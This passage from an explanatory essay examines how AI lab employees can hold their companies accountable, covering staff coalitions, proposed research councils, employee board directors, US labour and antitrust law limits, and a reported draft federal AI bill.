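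Staff can also use their leverage to protect a leader, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. When employees disagree with each other, executives can choose which group to satisfy and still claim to have listened to staff.

### Washington's complaint about inconsistency

Curi reports that policymakers are frustrated with AI companies for switching between opposing and supporting regulation. Any deal a lab makes with the Trump administration or another lab now has to satisfy the lab's own top scientists too. A lawmaker who drafts a bill around OpenAI's stated position may waste months if researchers then persuade the company to change that position. The lawmaker cannot easily summon those researchers to explain themselves.

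OpenAI's spokesperson told Curi, "We have a lot of debate inside OpenAI, and that's a good thing".

This is a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency. OpenAI would have gained little by continuing to support the Illinois liability bill after deciding it was wrong. Officials who want a dependable partner also have an interest in dealing with executives who can ignore their staff. Part of the trouble comes from what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, in which an organisation that answers to several groups with different standards will disappoint some of them whatever it does.

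Debate inside OpenAI lets staff take part in a decision, but it does not make the company accountable for the result. For that, OpenAI would have to explain its change of position to lawmakers who could question it. Chris Lehane's September blog post gave reasons for supporting the California bills, but it did not give lawmakers a chance to question the company.

### Giving staff a regular voice

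Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. The Irish Times reports that it began as an experimental side project to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin urged people thinking of leaving to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". The coalition concentrates on commitments that companies have already made, which gives staff with different politics a shared standard.

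In November, Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that safety-conscious employees should go further and form unions, or looser groups perhaps called research councils. A council could demand that a lab hire independent evaluators by a set date and disclose how it divides its computing power. It could also ask for the information needed to measure how quickly AI is speeding up AI research, and challenge dismissals like those at OpenAI in October.

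He thinks even executives whom staff trust could benefit from a council. Companies struggle to make credible promises when nobody inside can enforce them, so their promises are easier to believe if a council would publicise any they broke. The council would also give executives a regular forum to answer to. But its members would have no duty to the public, and its demands would reflect the views of whoever chose to join.

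Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a staff group, has asked for working groups of non-managers to have "significant ownership" of decisions about whether and how their part of Amazon uses AI. These working groups would also help decide how the company carries out AI-related layoffs. They would have more power than the review panel Alex Turner sought at Google, which could only have advised the chief executive.

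Employees could also elect directors. German law requires companies with more than 2,000 employees to give employee representatives half the seats on their supervisory boards, although a chair chosen by the shareholders can normally break a tie. American law has no such requirement. An elected employee director at a lab could see board papers, question the chief executive and vote on whether to dismiss them. These powers would satisfy every part of Bovens's definition.

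Such a director could not simply do what staff wanted. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance stockholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public purpose. An employee on the board would therefore have a legal duty to consider outsiders' interests, which other staff don't have. The director would also have to keep many board matters secret from the staff who elected them. Even a researcher on the board can misread colleagues, as Ilya Sutskever did in 2023, although they had not elected him.

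### What American labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Lawyers call this concerted activity. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled for seven workers whose employer had fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop. Alexander is therefore right that two researchers acting together could qualify for this protection.

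But workers must be pursuing their interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that they can seek to improve their position by appealing to lawmakers and the public, as well as to their employer. It added that some causes are too loosely connected to their jobs to qualify. Alexander therefore suggests choosing safety demands that also affect working conditions. He concedes that the risk of AI destroying the world probably wouldn't count, because the harm wouldn't be specific to the workplace.

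| What researchers do together | Likely protection |
|---|---|
| Ask for protection from retaliation when they report risks | Yes |
| Strike over the automation of their own jobs | Probably |
| Strike because their safety team has too few people | Probably |
| Strike to stop a Pentagon contract or a model's release | Probably not, unless they can show a real link to working conditions |
| Refuse one project while drawing full pay for other work | Generally no |
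| Attack a product in public without mentioning a labour dispute | Generally no |

The last row follows from a 1953 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians. They had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their dispute with the company. A lab could cite the case to defend firing researchers who publicly call its model dangerous.

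The Act also excludes supervisors, including many people who use their own judgement to direct others' work. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks lead research teams at Anthropic, so the Act may not protect them, even though executives would find people like them especially hard to replace.

The Supreme Court has let companies hire permanent replacements since 1938, even for employees who strike lawfully over their working conditions. Replaced strikers who offer to return generally have a right to be considered first when suitable jobs open, so Alexander overstates the company's power when he says it can fire them. He is probably right that scarcity protects top researchers better than the law does, but scarcity offers little protection to colleagues who are easier to replace.

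If most employees in a workplace vote for a union, the company must bargain with it in good faith over pay, hours and working conditions, but need not agree to anything. The Supreme Court held in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) that this duty does not cover some basic decisions about a business's direction, so a lab could probably refuse to negotiate over which models to train. Andrias adds that employers can delay recognition for months or years, and that the penalties for illegally firing organisers are almost nonexistent. Only 1.3% of workers in professional and technical services belong to a union. Alexander does not expect AI researchers to seek formal recognition.

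Despite these limits, unions of Hollywood writers and actors used strikes and collective bargaining to win rules on how studios could use AI with their scripts, voices and likenesses. But those demands were about their members' own work, so they fitted labour law much better than a demand to slow down AI development would.

The Act forbids an employer to dominate or finance an organisation that negotiates with it over working conditions. Researchers could set up a council at OpenAI themselves, but OpenAI might break the law if it founded and funded one to discuss staffing or dismissals. Amazon could face the same problem if it ran working groups that negotiated over layoffs.

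### Agreements between staff at rival labs

Staff at different companies already support one another's demands. In February 2026, two coalitions that included employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI urged their employers to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day.

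Alexander proposes strike agreements between labs, which would have more force. He thinks they could help executives who want to slow down but cannot arrange it among themselves. Two people told The New York Times, in an article that The Irish Times republished, that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed on a pause.

Labs have some reason to worry about antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding that engineers had defended as a way to protect public safety. Labs can still cooperate on some safety standards, but they cannot count on good intentions to make an agreement lawful.

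Congress has partly exempted workers from antitrust law since 1914 so that they can act together to pursue their interests as workers. A union can lose this exemption by combining with businesses. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against a New York electricians' union that had worked with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out other companies' products. If Altman and Amodei used their employees to arrange a pause that the two executives could not lawfully arrange themselves, a court might treat the pause as an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic.

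Alexander thinks his plan would be harder to defend legally if staff made a purely political demand or the two chief executives seemed to have encouraged it. He would still welcome an attempt, because he expects any penalty to be weak and thinks human-level AI might arrive before a court case ends. Researchers might judge the risk differently, since antitrust plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

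### What boards, auditors and regulators can do

| Check | What it can find out | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Can require executives to report to it | Can dismiss the chief executive, and at OpenAI its safety committee can halt a release | Directors are mostly part-time and rely on what others tell them |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Whatever its contract or the law lets it see | Can report failures | Usually cannot stop a project |
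| Regulator or court | Can demand evidence within its legal powers | Can impose fines or orders | Needs a law to enforce, and often acts slowly |
| Staff | See the work as it happens, though often only their own part | Can refuse work, leave or warn others | Cannot insist on an answer |

A board or regulator can require an answer from executives whom it could easily replace and who don't fear losing staff. Staff can object as soon as they notice a problem, before an auditor arrives or a legislature writes a rule. They can also investigate from inside. According to KJZZ, two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October did so after the Hugging Face attack.

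Staff can also try to strengthen the formal checks. In autumn 2026 it emerged that Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal AI bill. Wiblin says the draft would have let the government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved the case and took it to a single court in Washington. The government would have had to prove that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work, and any order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden most of the main state laws on advanced AI.

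Wiblin acknowledged that Anthropic had reason not to give broad powers to an administration that had been hostile to it. But he thought the bill would in practice leave the company to decide when to stop, and he complained that Anthropic's private approach had made it hard for staff or outsiders to object. After the criticism, Anthropic published a long defence and promised to rewrite the section on state laws, but by Wiblin's account it had not offered to let states halt a model's training.

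He asked Anthropic's employees to keep opposing the draft. If they succeeded, a regulator could stop a dangerous training run even when no researcher was willing to resign over it.
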